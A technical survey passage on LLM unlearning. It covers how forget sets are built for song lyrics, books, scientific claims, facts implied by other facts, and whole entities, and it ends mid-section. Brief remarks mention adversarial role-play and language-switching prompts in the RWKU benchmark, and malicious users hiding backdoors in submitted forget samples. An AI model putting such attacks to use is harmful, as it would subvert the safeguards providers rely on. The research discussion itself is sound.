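A song has a fixed wording, so its copies should be easier to find than all the ways of stating a fact. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested this with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The model should stop reproducing the words of a work but still be able to answer questions about its content. The benchmark therefore also includes 12,088 such questions, for example where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (the cupboard under the stairs).

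To measure reproduction, Jha and colleagues slide a window along each work, ten characters at a time. The model receives 100 characters as a prompt $x$, and they calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100 characters, $z$:

$$p_z = \prod_{t} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the continuation. They call a passage extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001. This may sound low, but someone who sampled a thousand continuations would have a 63% chance of getting the exact passage at least once. At about 25 tokens per 100 characters, the model has to give each correct token a probability of roughly 76% on average.

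The words of a famous song occur in many places besides lyrics sites. Jha and colleagues searched for *Never Gonna Give You Up* in a collection of texts that the Olmo 3 developers used late in training. Matches of five or more consecutive words covered 94.2% of the song, matches of 25 or more covered 56.4%, and the matches came from at least 147 documents. They found its lines in a Python file, a newspaper article about a flash mob and a food review that works the chorus into a passage about a sandwich, among other places. The search required identical characters, so it could miss a copy that differed only in capitalization.

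New songs spread quickly too. Morgan Wallen's *Smile* came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics and repeated some 50-word passages at least 10,000 times.

A corpus can also contain parts of a song before its release. The collection of texts that contained *Never Gonna Give You Up* predates *Red Terror* by the singer The Weeknd, yet matches of seven or more words cover about 20% of the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Another of his songs, *Drive*, is newer than both Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 32B, but both models give high probabilities to parts of its chorus, which is so repetitive that the first hundred characters make the next hundred largely predictable. Deleting copies of *Drive* from the training data could not prevent this, since there were none to delete. Even a model retrained without the target examples, which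 is the reference for example-level unlearning, can therefore fail a test that checks whether it reproduces a text.

### Forget sets from a search engine

Jha and colleagues tried to remove songs and books from six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they drew 50 works from which it could reproduce at least 5% of the passages, except for Olmo 3 7B, where only 38 works qualified. They meant to keep all other works in the model.

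Jha and colleagues built one kind of forget set with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They searched about 11% of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the Olmo 3 models, restricted to five subject areas such as entertainment and literature. For the four models from other families, this corpus is only a stand-in for their training data. They cut the best matches into prompts and continuations, with at most 128 per work, and ran SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the reference model.

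On average, the number of extractable passages fell by 21.4% for the works requested for removal and by 23.4% for the works meant to be kept. The models differed widely. Olmo 3 32B lost 43.1% of the passages from the requested works and 30.8% of those from the others, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 28.9% and 51.2% respectively. Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B hardly changed for either group of works.

The search may have missed most copies, which could explain the weak forgetting. Jha and colleagues therefore tried an "evaluation-aware" selection that needs no search. It puts every window of the requested works themselves into the forget set, including those that the test will use. A developer who used it would be tailoring the forget set to the test, but it shows what happens when the algorithm gets exactly the right text.

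With this selection, the number of extractable passages fell by 99.4% for the requested works, but it also fell by 86.3% for the works meant to stay. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 11,130 passages from works outside the request before unlearning and almost none afterward. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 64.6% to 27.0%. Qwen3 8B's score on the questions about content, which unlearning was supposed to leave unchanged, fell from 34.7% to 12.8%.

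Set size partly confounds the comparison between the two selections, because the evaluation-aware sets are much larger. For Olmo 3 32B, the evaluation-aware set contained 67,323 windows and the BM25 set contained 2,737. Because the number of passes over the data was fixed, the larger set also meant more updates. The retain set may also have contributed to the damage. It consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages in every run, so the retain loss did little to protect other songs. Jha and colleagues did not test whether adding some lyrics to the retain set would have helped.

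They tested whether the results depend on the unlearning algorithm by running two others, RMU and UNDIAL, on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains a model to reproduce its original output probabilities, but with those of the target tokens lowered. The table shows averages over Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B.

| Forget set | Algorithm | Fall in requested passages | Fall in other passages | Change in general abilities (points) |
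|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25 | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25 | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

Using the same BM25 sets, UNDIAL removed almost everything while SimNPO had little effect, so an incomplete search cannot be the main reason for SimNPO's weak results. The settings may explain some of the difference. UNDIAL made two passes over the data with equal weights for forgetting and retaining, whereas SimNPO made one pass with the forget loss weighted at an eighth of the retain loss.

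No algorithm became more selective as its forgetting got stronger. Whenever one removed nearly all the requested passages, it also removed most of the others. But UNDIAL left the models' general abilities almost intact, which suggests that it mainly weakened their ability to recite any text. That might satisfy a publisher, but not a user who wants a model to quote a poem long out of copyright.

### Covering other wordings

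A developer who wants to remove a fact instead of a text has to deal with wordings that may not appear in any document. BiForget, a system by Xu and colleagues, generates these wordings with the same model that is to forget the fact. It asks the model to rephrase each statement from a different perspective or in a different style while preserving the meaning, then adds both the original and the new version to the forget set. To get more varied output, it changes the sampling temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words.

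The system can repeat this for several rounds. From the second round on, it checks at intervals whether the forget set is still becoming more varied. It converts every text into a vector, calculates the average distance between all pairs, and stops when that average changes by less than 0.001. On TOFU, the average often settled so early that one round was enough, which gives one paraphrase per statement.

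The stopping rule does not reliably show whether the paraphrases cover the possible wordings. The smallest TOFU task has 40 question-answer pairs. After one round, the forget set has 80 texts, which gives 3,160 pairwise comparisons. Only 40 of these compare two versions of the same statement. The other 99% compare different statements, so the average can be stable while many ways of expressing each fact are still missing.

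Xu and colleagues report TOFU's forget quality, a p-value that is high when a test cannot distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained reference. With two authors to forget, adding paraphrases raised it from 0.01 to 0.14 for gradient ascent and from 0.27 to 0.33 for NPO. The largest gain, from 0.08 to 0.92, came with OBLIVIATE, an algorithm from the same group. Without paraphrases, OBLIVIATE scored 0.08, 0.05 and 0.81 for two, ten and twenty authors. These scores vary so much that one large gain is weak evidence. For ten authors, no method scored above 0.21 even with paraphrases. The gains are consistent but mostly small, and since paraphrasing at least doubles the forget set, longer training may account for part of them.

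### Scientific claims in two sets of questions

Leaving some wordings of a statement out of the forget set directly tests whether forgetting extends to new wordings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does this for claims from scientific papers. A developer might want to remove such claims after a retraction. The paper's benchmark, SciUnlearn, covers 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine and 141 from retracted papers. The papers come from Dolma, an open training corpus, so the Olmo models have probably seen them.

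One of the claims is that fine-tuning a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better at ranking the skills needed for English titles and worse for titles in other languages. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions: two each in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason form (where the model judges whether a stated reason explains an assertion). Paul and colleagues discarded questions that Olmo 3 7B could not answer reliably. They divided the rest into two sets that cover the same claims but share no questions. If unlearning one set removes the claims, the model should also fail the other set.

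In the computer science test, gradient difference on the first set reduced Olmo's exact matches with the correct answers from 94.2% to 58.2%. On the second set, matches fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%, a loss of about five questions out of 536. These runs used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Adjusting all the weights instead gave similar results, 55.6% on the first set and 87.1% on the second.

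The true/false questions may exaggerate the gap. After unlearning, Olmo got 68 of 101 wrong in the first set and none in the second. In the example Paul and colleagues give, the correct answer is "true" for the first-set question and "false" for its counterpart in the second. If they split all the questions this way, a model that had learned to answer "false" would fail the first set and pass the second, whether or not it retained the claims. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence, since always giving the same answer would not help with them, and they show that Olmo retained the claims. It answered 129 of 138 correctly in the second set and 117 of 138 in the first, even though it had trained on that set.

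Forgetting did carry over in some runs that used NPO with a retain loss on Llama 3 8B. The table compares two of these runs with the Olmo result. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and subject | Questions in the forget set | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, computer science | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
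| Llama, medicine | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama, retracted papers | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

In both Llama runs, the model lost much of its general knowledge along with the claims. This broad damage could explain some of the carry-over, but probably not all of it. In medicine, scores fell by 41 points on the second set and 17 on MMLU, but hardly changed on ARC-Challenge, a separate test of school science. Llama's scores on the medical questions in the retain set rose, from 82.7% to 94.5% on those about the context of the same papers, so a developer who checked only the retain set would have missed the damage.

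Paul and colleagues also found that papers that lost answers in both sets tended to have fewer citations than papers that lost answers only in the set used for unlearning. They attribute this to other texts repeating the claims of widely cited papers, so that the model learns those claims from many places. If they are right, famous claims will be the hardest to remove. However, a citation count only roughly measures how often a claim appears in a training corpus, and the finding is a correlation across a few dozen papers.

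However, gradient difference also had an effect outside the quiz formats. On 50 open-ended questions about computer science claims, it raised Olmo's average loss on the correct answers from 1.39 to 2.59. Paul and colleagues give no corresponding figure for claims that were meant to stay, so it is hard to tell whether Olmo forgot the targeted claims or got worse in general.

### Facts that follow from other facts

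Even a forget set with every possible wording of a fact would not cover the other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. Suppose a model knows three things:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

Someone asks for the first fact to be removed, and the developer removes it in every wording. A user can still ask the model who Wyatt's father is and who Camila's husband is, then combine the answers using the rule

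$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

With Camila as $X$, Wyatt as $Y$ and Xavier as $Z$, the deleted fact follows from the rule and the other two facts. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove either of those two facts.

Wu and colleagues call a removal deep if nobody can deduce the target from what remains. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $R$ a set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules, including through several steps. Unlearning a fact $k$ is deep if

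$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

A minimal set $U^*$ achieves this without any unnecessary deletions. In the example there are two such sets, which consist of the target and either Wyatt's father or Camila's husband. Wu and colleagues score a method by how much of a minimal set it removes (recall) and how much of everything else it leaves in place (accuracy):

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

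where the accuracy uses the minimal set that gave the highest recall. Add Xavier's year of birth to the example as a fourth fact. A method that removes only the target has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. One that removes all three family relationships has a recall of 1, but an accuracy of 1/2, because it should have kept one of them along with the year of birth.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules, and fine-tuned four models on the facts. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Removing one relationship deeply could require deleting more than ten facts, and for over half of the relationships in the dataset, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete.

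No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 when its settings were strong enough for a recall of at least 0.8. At that accuracy, the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts when one relationship was removed. Removing only the target was easy, and gradient ascent did it without much loss of accuracy.

These methods had little chance of doing better, because their forget set contained only the target fact. They could remove the facts about Wyatt's father or Camila's husband only as a side effect, and side effects are strongest on related facts. With gradient ascent at the required recall, the Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The experiment therefore shows that training on the target fact alone does not produce deep unlearning. It does not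 test how well the same algorithms would work with a complete minimal set as the forget set.

The logical definition is also too narrow. The rule about husbands and fathers has exceptions, since Camila may be Wyatt's stepmother, so an outsider who knows the two remaining facts has good reason to suspect that Wyatt is her son but cannot prove it. For many privacy requests a good guess is harmful enough, and a test based on strict deduction would miss it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) instead uses a powerful language model as an adversarial judge of what someone could infer from correlated facts. It also warns that a model's knowledge of a fact can be weak before unlearning, especially for obscure people, and that ignoring this can make unlearning look more successful than it was.

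To block an inference, a developer has to work backwards from the target, finding the premises that support it and choosing which to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) contrasts this with the more familiar problem in model editing, where someone changes a fact and checks whether its consequences change too. BiForget's paraphrases do not help find the supporting premises, because "Wyatt's father is Xavier" is not a paraphrase of "Camila has a child."

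Wu and colleagues' scores treat all minimal sets as equally good, but the people described by the facts might prefer one set to another. If Camila asks a developer to remove the fact that Wyatt is her child, the developer also has to remove either her marriage to Xavier or Xavier's relationship to his son. The second option would delete a fact about two other people who didn't ask for its removal.

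## Removing everything a model knows about an entity

Camila Flores might want the model to lose everything it has learned about her, not just one family relationship, including facts she doesn't know it has. This is an entity-level request, and nobody can list in advance everything it covers.

Searching the training data would not reliably find everything a model has learned about an entity. Developers usually keep their corpora private, and Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) add in *OPT-OUT* that picking out all the data about one person would be extremely hard even with full access. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the forget set as every training text that contains the entity's name. The paper notes that this rule may miss texts that concern the entity only implicitly, such as an accident report that mentions "the driver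 of the red van".

Even a complete collection of texts about an entity would show only what the model was trained on, and models retain different things. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Llama 3 8B regularly produced the full name "Taylor Alison Swift" when questioned about Taylor Swift, while Llama 2 7B did not. Developers usually handle a request to remove an entity by unlearning a list of samples related to it, as Qiu and colleagues note. This succeeds only if the model also forgets everything else it knows about the entity.

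### Asking the model what it knows

Ma and colleagues get the list from the model itself. Their first stage needs only the model and the entity's name. They ask the model to write questions about the entity. They then keep the questions that contain the name and discard repeats. The model answers each remaining question by greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token.

A model will often answer a question whether or not it has learned the answer, so Ma and colleagues ask it five times whether the answer is correct. They shuffle the order of "Yes" and "No" because a model may pick an option because of its position. Only question-answer pairs that get a "Yes" all five times enter the forget set. In the second stage, they run an ordinary unlearning algorithm on these pairs.

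To measure how much this procedure misses, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the TOFU authors and removed 20 of them, one at a time. In one set of runs, the forget set was the author's 20 original question-answer pairs, and in the other it was 20 pairs the model had written. The retain set was general trivia questions. They tested both sets of runs on the original pairs.

In the table, forget quality is TOFU's p-value, so higher is better. The last two columns give the average probability per token of the original answers.

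| Algorithm | Forget quality, original pairs | Forget quality, self-made pairs | Answer probability, original pairs | Answer probability, self-made pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.1740 | 0.1012 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference | 0.3604 | 0.1177 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | 0.2430 | 0.1007 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
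| Training to refuse | 0.2981 | 0.2765 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.5253 | 0.0875 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

NPO was the best method with the original pairs and the worst with the self-made ones. With a smaller model, Phi-1.5, NPO's forget quality dropped about as steeply, from 0.5104 to 0.0794, barely above the untouched model's 0.0655. Ma and colleagues suggest that current algorithms concentrate on the forget set itself instead of generalizing within the entity.

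NPO's updates weaken as the self-made pairs become improbable. This protects it from collapse, but may contribute to the result because the remaining updates do little to suppress the original answers. Gradient ascent's updates do not weaken in this way, and it reduced the probability of the original answers to 0.04 even with the self-made pairs. But it also lowered the probability of correct answers about other invented authors from 0.99 to 0.48, compared with 0.86 under NPO.

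Training to refuse appeared to generalize as an entity-level request requires, scoring almost the same with either forget set, but Ma and colleagues conclude that it makes refusals more likely without truly removing the model's knowledge of the author. The original answers kept more than a third of their probability, and the model still picked the correct answer from six options about half the time.

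Their results suggest that the choice of forget set mattered so little because the model had learned to refuse questions about invented authors in general. Before unlearning, the model's replies reproduced 98% of the wording of the correct answers about the other invented authors. After refusal training on one author, this fell to 8% with the original pairs and 14% with the self-made ones. The usual measure of remaining usefulness, which left these other authors out, rose from 0.63 to over 0.72.

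All the scores in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Ma and colleagues report each method at the point where its forget quality first peaked. A developer without the target set could not find that point.

### Better questions or more of them

Ma and colleagues suspected that the self-made pairs covered too little of what the model knew. They measure this with knowledge coverage. Let $F$ be the forget set, $T$ the target set, and $B(i,j)$ the BERTScore of pair $i$ in $F$ and pair $j$ in $T$, which uses a language model's internal representations to estimate how similar two texts are. Each forget pair counts only towards the target pair that it resembles most, written $j^*(i)$:

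$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} M(j), \qquad M(j) = \max_{i \in F:\; j^*(i) = j} B(i,j)$$

If no forget pair has $j$ as its closest match, $M(j)$ is zero. Twenty questions about an author's birthplace would therefore score poorly, because $M(j)$ would be zero for most of the target pairs.

The self-made sets had an average coverage of 0.31. Coverage combines the number of matches with their closeness, so this score could mean near-perfect matches for 7 of the 20 target pairs or loose matches for 13. Replacing a quarter of the self-made pairs with original ones raised coverage to 0.45, and replacing half raised it to 0.60. Forget quality improved for most algorithms as coverage rose, and the models stayed about as useful as before.

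In practice, a developer has no original pairs to swap in and can only prompt the model for more. Going from 10 self-made pairs to 40 raised coverage from 0.21 to 0.41, but the average number of rounds of questioning rose from 1 to almost 36, because the model kept repeating itself or failing its own check. Forget quality improved for all five algorithms, but every algorithm except refusal training also made the model noticeably less useful in general. Ma and colleagues attribute this loss to the larger number of weight updates. Forty self-made pairs still covered less than 20 pairs of which half were original, so the choice of questions matters more than their number.

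In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), the model writes facts about the target as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "Carmen Montenegro, genre, historical fiction", along with sentences that explain who or what the target is. The developer then makes the model unlearn both.

Knowledge about TOFU's invented authors may also be easier to remove than knowledge about real people. Ma and colleagues compared 20 of these invented authors with 20 celebrities whom Llama 2 had learned about in its original training. When used to remove an invented author, three of the five algorithms damaged knowledge about other invented authors more than they damaged general knowledge. Ma and colleagues found no such gap for the celebrities, and infer that knowledge from a brief fine-tuning is more fragile.

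### Hundreds of questions from Wikipedia

Choi and colleagues draw on an outside source, Wikipedia, for facts about real people. Their dataset, ELUDe, covers 20 entities from the site's most viewed pages. They had GPT-4o turn every paragraph of each page into as many question-answer pairs as it could, then removed near-duplicates. This gave 15,651 forget samples, or about 780 per entity, compared with the 20 per entity that Ma and colleagues used.

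For each target, Choi and colleagues also chose ten neighbours, all of them people. A neighbour's page and the target's page had to link to each other, and the neighbour had to rank in the top ten by page views. Some neighbours belonged to several targets, so there were 144 distinct neighbours, and their pages supplied 90,954 retain samples.

Their method, Opt-Out, adds a third term to NPO and the usual retain loss:

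$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + L_r + \lambda\, SW(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $SW$ for the sliced Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two heaps of sand is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Computing it exactly for billions of weights is infeasible, so Choi and colleagues project the weights onto random directions, calculate the distance along each, and average the results.

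An ordinary distance penalizes each weight for moving from its starting value. The Wasserstein distance penalizes only changes in the overall distribution of weights, so two weights could swap values without penalty. Choi and colleagues hypothesize that this permits large changes to the weights that matter for unlearning while limiting changes to the others. The two other terms have to determine which weights matter, because the penalty doesn't identify them.

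They tested Opt-Out on five of the targets with Llama 3.1 8B. Because they had no reference model, they defined forget quality differently from TOFU, as a combined score from 0 to 100 for how far the model has lost the answers. The original model scored 45.5, NPO with a retain term 82.6, and Opt-Out 87.8. Both methods reduced the corresponding score for retained knowledge from 51.2 to 46.6. NPO without a retain term reached 89.7 on forgetting, but its score for retained knowledge fell to zero.

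The Wasserstein term therefore adds about five points. Replacing it with the Chebyshev distance, which measures only the largest change, gave 86.3, so a large part of the gain does not depend on optimal transport. Choi and colleagues also warn that the model can still produce gibberish after unlearning.

A more basic problem is that Opt-Out measures forget quality on the same questions that the algorithm trained on. Hundreds of questions per person make this a broader test than 20 pairs would, but it does not measure whether the model has lost facts that are missing from the person's Wikipedia page.

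### Editing the facts about a real person

*RWKU* (2024) is a separate benchmark for real people. It has 13,131 questions about 200 famous people, an average of 66 each. These consist of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, some of which ask the model to play a role, switch languages, or name the person from a description. Another 11,379 questions test knowledge about neighbours. The team used open-source models to filter out questions about facts that models did not already know. Ma and colleagues object that the benchmark still covers particular facts about a person instead of the whole person, which is true of any finite test.

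In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) used RWKU to test a method based on model editing. Editing methods locate the weights that supply a fact and calculate a change to them without the many small steps of fine-tuning. They usually edit each fact separately. Han and colleagues argue that separate edits for one person can change the weights in conflicting directions, so the model retains some facts about that person.

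Their method starts with facts about the person from the database Wikidata, which it turns into sentences and paraphrases. For each of these prompts, it finds a small vector that makes the model answer "unknown" when added to the internal representation at the end of the person's name. A consistency penalty keeps the altered representations close to one another. The method then looks for a weight change $\Delta$ that produces these shifts and does little else:

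$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert \Delta K_f - R \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_r \rVert^2$$

The columns of $K_f$ are the inputs that the edited layer receives for the prompts about the person, $R$ contains the desired shifts in its output, and $K_r$ contains inputs for unrelated facts, which the edit should leave alone. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$\Delta = R K_f^{\top} \left(K_r K_r^{\top} + K_f K_f^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

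Han and colleagues estimate $K_r K_r^{\top}$ from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts and spread the edit over several layers. About 70 well-chosen prompts per person were enough, and the edit ran on a single 40 GB GPU.

The table gives their results for 100 people, removed one at a time. Each score is the percentage of the correct answers' wording that the model still reproduced. MEMIT is an earlier editing method without the consistency penalty, and the NPO runs adjusted all the weights.

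| Method | Llama 3 8B, target | Llama 3 8B, neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B, target | Llama 3.1 8B, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 | 19.8 | 64.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 22.5 | 66.0 |
| Prompt only | 12.8 | 55.7 | 12.0 | 19.4 |

Consistency-aware editing removed more than MEMIT but also did more damage to the neighbours. Its advantage over NPO was clear on Llama 3 but small on Llama 3.1. In a separate test with ten people, the neighbour score on Llama 3 fell from 87.6 to 53.5, a much larger loss than the average for the full hundred. General abilities hardly changed in either test.

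Han and colleagues found that the method works less well when a question does not name the person. On Llama 3.1, the score fell from 73% to 10% for simple questions, and from 94% to 26% for questions that describe the person and ask for the name. This fits the design, since the method calculates its edit at the last token of the name.

They also removed five people from Llama 3, one after another, and report that earlier removals held. But according to their figures, the removals also damaged the model's knowledge of people not yet removed. The fourth person, listed only as Warren, scored 0.76 after the removal of Bruce Lee and 0.26 after that of Jackie Chan. A developer who received only the first three requests would therefore have erased most of what the model knew about Warren without being asked to.

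### Growing a forget set from a name

*From Anchors to Supervision* argues against letting people submit their own forget sets. They would have to send the provider the information they want removed, and a malicious user could include other people's data or hide a backdoor in the samples. The paper's system, MAGE, accepts only a name or a short description and builds the forget set by questioning the model.

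MAGE asks the model ten times for short statements about the target and extracts the people, works, dates and other items mentioned. For real people, it keeps the items that appear in at least two of the ten responses. It then asks how each of these relates to the target, which produces further items. The result is a graph in which the weight $w(u,v)$ of a link shows how often questions about $u$ led to $v$. To choose material for the forget set, MAGE takes random walks from the target, moving from $u$ to $v$ with probability

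$$p(v \mid u) \propto \frac{w(u,v)}{1 + n(v)}$$

where $n(v)$ counts earlier visits to $v$. The walks favour strong associations but gradually turn to neglected ones. For each step, the model writes a question and answer, such as which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014 (Taylor Swift). Walks that avoid the target supply questions about neighbours, which can serve as retain data.

The next table compares forget sets on eight people who are in both RWKU and ELUDe. All runs applied NPO to Llama 2 7B without a retain term. The first two columns of scores again show how much of the correct answers the model reproduced, and the last shows its TriviaQA score.

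| Forget set | Target | Neighbours | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 69.0 | 40.6 |
| Ma and colleagues' procedure | 68.4 | 67.9 | 46.6 |
| ELUDe | 36.9 | 45.3 | 15.3 |
| MAGE | 33.0 | 40.4 | 16.6 |

The questions from Ma and colleagues' procedure had no useful effect. Without consulting Wikipedia, MAGE removed slightly more than ELUDe, but the model lost more of its score on general trivia (59%) than on the target (51%). Gradient ascent with the neighbour questions as retain data did less damage than NPO, but the model again lost the most on trivia (39%), compared with 28% on the target and 15% on neighbours.

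*From Anchors to Supervision* compares recovered profiles of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author in TOFU, with his true profile. Ma and colleagues' procedure recovered his birthplace and his parents' occupations (florist and game developer), but not his year of birth, prize or books. MAGE recovered his year of birth, prize and books at least partly, but missed his parents' occupations. Neither produced his gender. Such omissions are easy to spot for an invented author, but nobody would notice them for a private person whose full profile is unknown.

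The model can also invent facts about the target. To test whether this matters, the MAGE team used GPT-4 to sort the forget samples into correct and incorrect ones and ran gradient ascent on different mixtures. The results hardly changed, even when every statement in the forget set was false. The team infers that matching the model's memorized patterns matters more than factual accuracy. Given the losses on trivia, gradient ascent may instead be suppressing answers so broadly that the content of the samples makes little difference.

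### Blocking a name

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and stop it from answering. Choi and colleagues tested a system prompt instructing the model to say it did not know the answer to any question about the entity. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised their forget quality score from 45.5 to 64.8 with almost no loss of other knowledge. On the smaller Phi-3.5, the prompt improved forgetting by less than two points and lowered the score for retained knowledge by more than eight. Han and colleagues' prompt-only method blocked more questions about the target than their editing method did, but on Llama 3.1 it also made the model useless for most questions about neighbours.

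A provider can instead filter the model's output and withhold every reply that contains a certain name. This isn't unlearning, because the weights don't change and anyone who runs the model without the filter can still get the information. The filter also lets through any reply that doesn't contain the name, such as one that gives the address of "the driver in the accident". A filter can still be a sensible first response to an urgent request, since a provider can install it quickly and remove it if it proves too broad, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

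Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) warns that a method can suppress the answer while leaving a trace of the person in the model's internal representations. None of the existing methods it tested combined few leaks, a weaker internal trace and little damage to other abilities. Its own method did so on most, but not all, of the standard models tested.

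### Where an entity ends

Like Ron's friendship with Harry, Camila's marriage to Xavier is a fact about two people, so removing her completely also removes some of the model's information about him. The same is true of the company she founded and the school she attended. One could keep the other party's side of each fact without her name, so that the model retains the information that Xavier is married and that the company has a founder. This compromise seems reasonable for a school with thousands of former pupils, but it is harder to accept for a widower whose book is about his wife.

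The datasets deal with shared facts only indirectly. ELUDe requires every neighbour's page to mention the target, and GPT-4o turned those pages into retain samples, so some samples may state facts about the person the algorithm is supposed to remove. Choi and colleagues assume that the forget and retain sets do not overlap, but two sets with no question in common can still contain the same fact, such as a marriage. MAGE avoids the most obvious conflict by keeping the target out of the walks that produce its neighbour questions, but this does not protect the shared facts.

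Places create a similar difficulty. The driver in the accident report can reasonably ask that the model forget she was involved, but the town may have lowered a speed limit because of the accident. Deleting every text that names her would also remove the explanation for the speed limit.

Namesakes make it unclear who the entity is. If a private person shares a name with a footballer, a model questioned about that name will mostly produce facts about the footballer and then confirm them. Ma and colleagues' procedure would put those facts in the forget set, so the developer would remove knowledge of the footballer instead of the private person. MAGE's short description of the target helps with the questioning, but it may not confine the later weight changes to the right person, because the two share a name. The neighbour tests would be unlikely to detect the damage, since ELUDe and RWKU choose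 neighbours by their connection to the target, not by their names.

Many people would want only some facts about themselves removed, and the public may have a legitimate interest in others, such as a disciplinary ruling against a doctor. An entity-level method cannot make these distinctions unless someone first sorts the facts into public and private, which turns the request back into a list of statements. Savelli and colleagues say tests for such partial deletions are lacking because it is difficult to write questions that isolate one fact without involving others.

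ELUDe and RWKU also rely on famous people, because researchers need to be sure that the model knows the people they test it on. A more typical candidate for erasure is someone known from a few local news reports. The model's knowledge of her is probably patchy, so its answers may contain more inventions than facts, and there is no Wikipedia page to check the answers against.

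## Removing a whole field of knowledge

A field such as virology poses the opposite problem from an obscure person, because there is far more text about it than a developer could collect. Xu and colleagues specify a field with a function $\phi$ that takes a text and returns the name of the domain it belongs to. For a target domain $q$, the real forget set is

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D : \phi(x) = q\}$$

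and the ideal one adds every equivalent text outside the training corpus $D$. No developer can write out the ideal set, so Xu and colleagues aim for a synthetic set of texts that $\phi$ assigns to $q$ and that covers as much of the domain as possible.

The function $\phi$ assigns each text to exactly one domain, but a paper on how a virus enters human cells belongs to vaccine research as much as to biosecurity. Xu and colleagues define $\phi$ only for texts in the training corpus but use it to sort newly generated ones, so in practice it has to be a classifier, which will make some mistakes.

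Training on a synthetic or collected forget set replaces an average over the whole domain with an average over $n$ texts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x;\theta) \mid \phi(x) = q\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the forget loss on one text. More texts from the same source make the estimate less noisy, but they do not add what the source leaves out. A forget set of research papers may contain almost nothing from laboratory manuals or histories of warfare. The developer has to hope that forgetting spreads from the parts of the field in the sample to the parts outside it.

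### From Hogwarts to biosecurity

*Who's Harry Potter?*, an early attempt by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft to remove a domain, had this difficulty even with all the novels in the forget set. They wanted to know what a model that had not been trained on the books would predict at each point in the text, so that they could train the real model to make the same predictions.

They estimated these predictions in two ways. They first trained a copy of the model further on the novels and looked for words that it now predicted more strongly. Let $v$ be the list of scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens. The estimate is

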